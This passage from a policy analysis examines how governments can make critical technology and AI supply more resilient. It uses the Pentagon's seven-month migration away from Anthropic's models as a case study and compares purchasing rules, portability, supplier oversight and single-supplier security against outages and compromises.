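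Insurance helps even less with the harm that matters most here. If a compromised court rules unfairly in an election dispute, a payout can replace the court's computers but can't make up for the ruling.

### The Pentagon's change of supplier

The best current example of what diversifying involves is the US defence department, which recently paid to stop depending on one AI supplier. It did so because of the supplier's terms, not because of a security compromise.

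The Pentagon had already contracted with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to help it develop uses for AI, as Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. But Anthropic's models were the first on its classified networks, according to Toh and Mullins, and Michael later said that the department had been "single-threaded" on that one vendor. The contracts with the other three companies didn't help much while their models were not connected to the systems that mattered.

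Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates of the dispute from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic kept its bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses, and it refused on 26 February. He formally declared its products a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove them as soon as practical and within 180 days.

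That gave staff until 2 September. According to Michael, most of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and the Maven targeting system had switched months earlier. The rest took longer. In early October the BBC learned that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, as BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, reports that the department had planned to finish by the end of August but missed the date because so many systems contained Claude. The change took about seven months from order to completion.

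Michael told reporters that the move had gone very well. He said soldiers who used Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was defending his own decision, and in late October Toh and Mullins were still unsure whether the department had found an adequate replacement. However, some of the reports they rely on date from March, when the move had barely begun.

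In May, Michael had promised that the department would "never again" depend on a single model. He presented its agreements with eight companies as a step towards that: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Amazon and Oracle are there largely for their clouds and Nvidia for its chips, so the agreements do not provide eight independent replacements for Claude. Rand Waldron, a vice-president at Oracle, told Washington Technology that the department wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers" and was asking cloud companies to make their services work together so that it could change models again later.

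The courts have disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful, but neither ruling suggests that Anthropic's products were compromised. In September the appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Reuters reports that the majority worried that overly restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail, which is a concern about withdrawal. A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under another law. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Lin also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

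Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case it had lost. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Taxpayers are paying for the migration, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The government also risked losing a useful defensive tool. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, officials drafted plans to let some agencies use it despite the dispute. A government that often excludes suppliers could end up with less diversity than it started with.

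Having several models on classified networks may still give some protection against a compromise, because an intruder at one provider would no longer reach all of the department's classified AI work. But seven months is far too long to wait after discovering an intruder. To avoid that wait, the department would need a second model already working in the same systems and staff who knew how to use it, rather than just a contract that let it start installing one.

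### Four policies compared

Governments can require separate suppliers, make it easier to switch, supervise the suppliers that everyone depends on, or spend more on protecting one supplier. They often justify all four as "resilience", which hides how differently these measures perform against an outage than against a compromise.

| Policy | Against an outage | Against a compromise |
|---|---|---|
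| Purchasing rules that require separate suppliers | Some institutions keep working | One capture reaches fewer institutions, if the suppliers share little |
| Portability requirements | Customers can move to a replacement sooner | Customers can leave after discovery, but can't recover secrets |
| Oversight of critical suppliers | Regulators can test recovery plans and find shared dependence | Regulators can press for better security, but one capture still reaches every customer |
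| Better security at one supplier | Little effect, unless it also improves reliability | A capture by outsiders becomes less likely, but just as wide if it happens |

**Purchasing rules** are the only one of the four that directly limits how many institutions a captured supplier can reach. They also address the externality, because a government or parliament can consider the risk to the whole country, which individual directors have no reason to do. A rule meant to protect against joint compromise should name the institutions that must not share a supplier, such as a ministry and its auditor, and the functions that must be separate, such as logins and payments. Capping each company's share of total spending would be easier to administer, but a supplier with only 20% of the market could still serve both the ministry and its auditor.

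The Pentagon had planned to give a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion to Microsoft alone, but it cancelled the contract in 2021 and divided the replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022. Waldron cites that arrangement as a model for buying AI. It gives the department a choice of suppliers, but it doesn't ensure that two offices that check each other will choose different ones.

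Diversity also requires several suppliers to stay in business. Toh and Mullins describe how American defence companies merged into a few dominant firms as budgets shrank after the Cold War, while costs did not fall. A government that wants to still have three suppliers in ten years may have to give the third-best one regular work and accept a worse product for some jobs.

Portability requirements make it cheaper to leave a supplier. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to remove obstacles to switching and bans switching charges from January 2027. This helps customers when a supplier raises its prices, withdraws its service or suffers a long outage. In 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Tech Policy Press. A customer that could move its files and programs to another company's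 computers would have recovered much more easily than one that had to rebuild everything.

Portability mostly helps after a compromise. It can make theft easier, because a function that lets a customer export all its data in an hour lets an intruder with an administrator's password do the same. Institutions can reduce this danger by requiring two people to approve a full export. Portability also helps indirectly, because more institutions may be willing to try a minority supplier if switching is cheap.

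Oversight of critical suppliers is most advanced in finance. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks must assess whether they depend too heavily on one technology supplier and have a plan for leaving it. The act lets them use several suppliers but doesn't require it. European regulators can also directly supervise the most important suppliers, and in November 2025 they named the first 19, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They can inspect these companies, recommend changes and fine those that refuse to cooperate with an investigation.

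Britain has a similar system. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party, which must then report serious incidents to the financial regulators and test whether its services would survive severe disruption. Both systems let regulators see how many banks depend on the same company, which no single bank can see.

Much of this concerns keeping services running, so it is better suited to outages than to compromise. The European act covers compromise to some extent, because it requires the most important banks to hire testers to attack their live systems at least every three years. These tests may find holes before an attacker does, but they probably won't find a secret loyalty in an AI model or an insider at the supplier. The rules also don't cover courts, election offices or armies.

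Schneier favours better security at the one supplier. He contrasts the lobster, which lays thousands of eggs and ignores them, with the bird, which lays a few and works hard to protect them. He argues that computer systems are more like the bird's eggs, so protecting the systems we have matters even more than adding variety.

The economics support him up to a point. Most institutions can't afford a security team that costs £100 million a year, but a supplier with 10 million customers can pay for one with £10 a year from each. The break-even example suggests how good the team would have to be. If the separate suppliers have the 2% common shock, a single supplier matches them, before running costs, when its yearly risk is about 3.2% for an L of 20, or about 2.3% for an L of 100.

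A very good supplier might manage that against outside attackers, but its customers would have trouble confirming it, because a supplier with a 2% risk and one with a 5% risk will each usually go ten years without a known disaster. The security team also wouldn't protect customers from the supplier's own leaders, who can order the team to stand aside.
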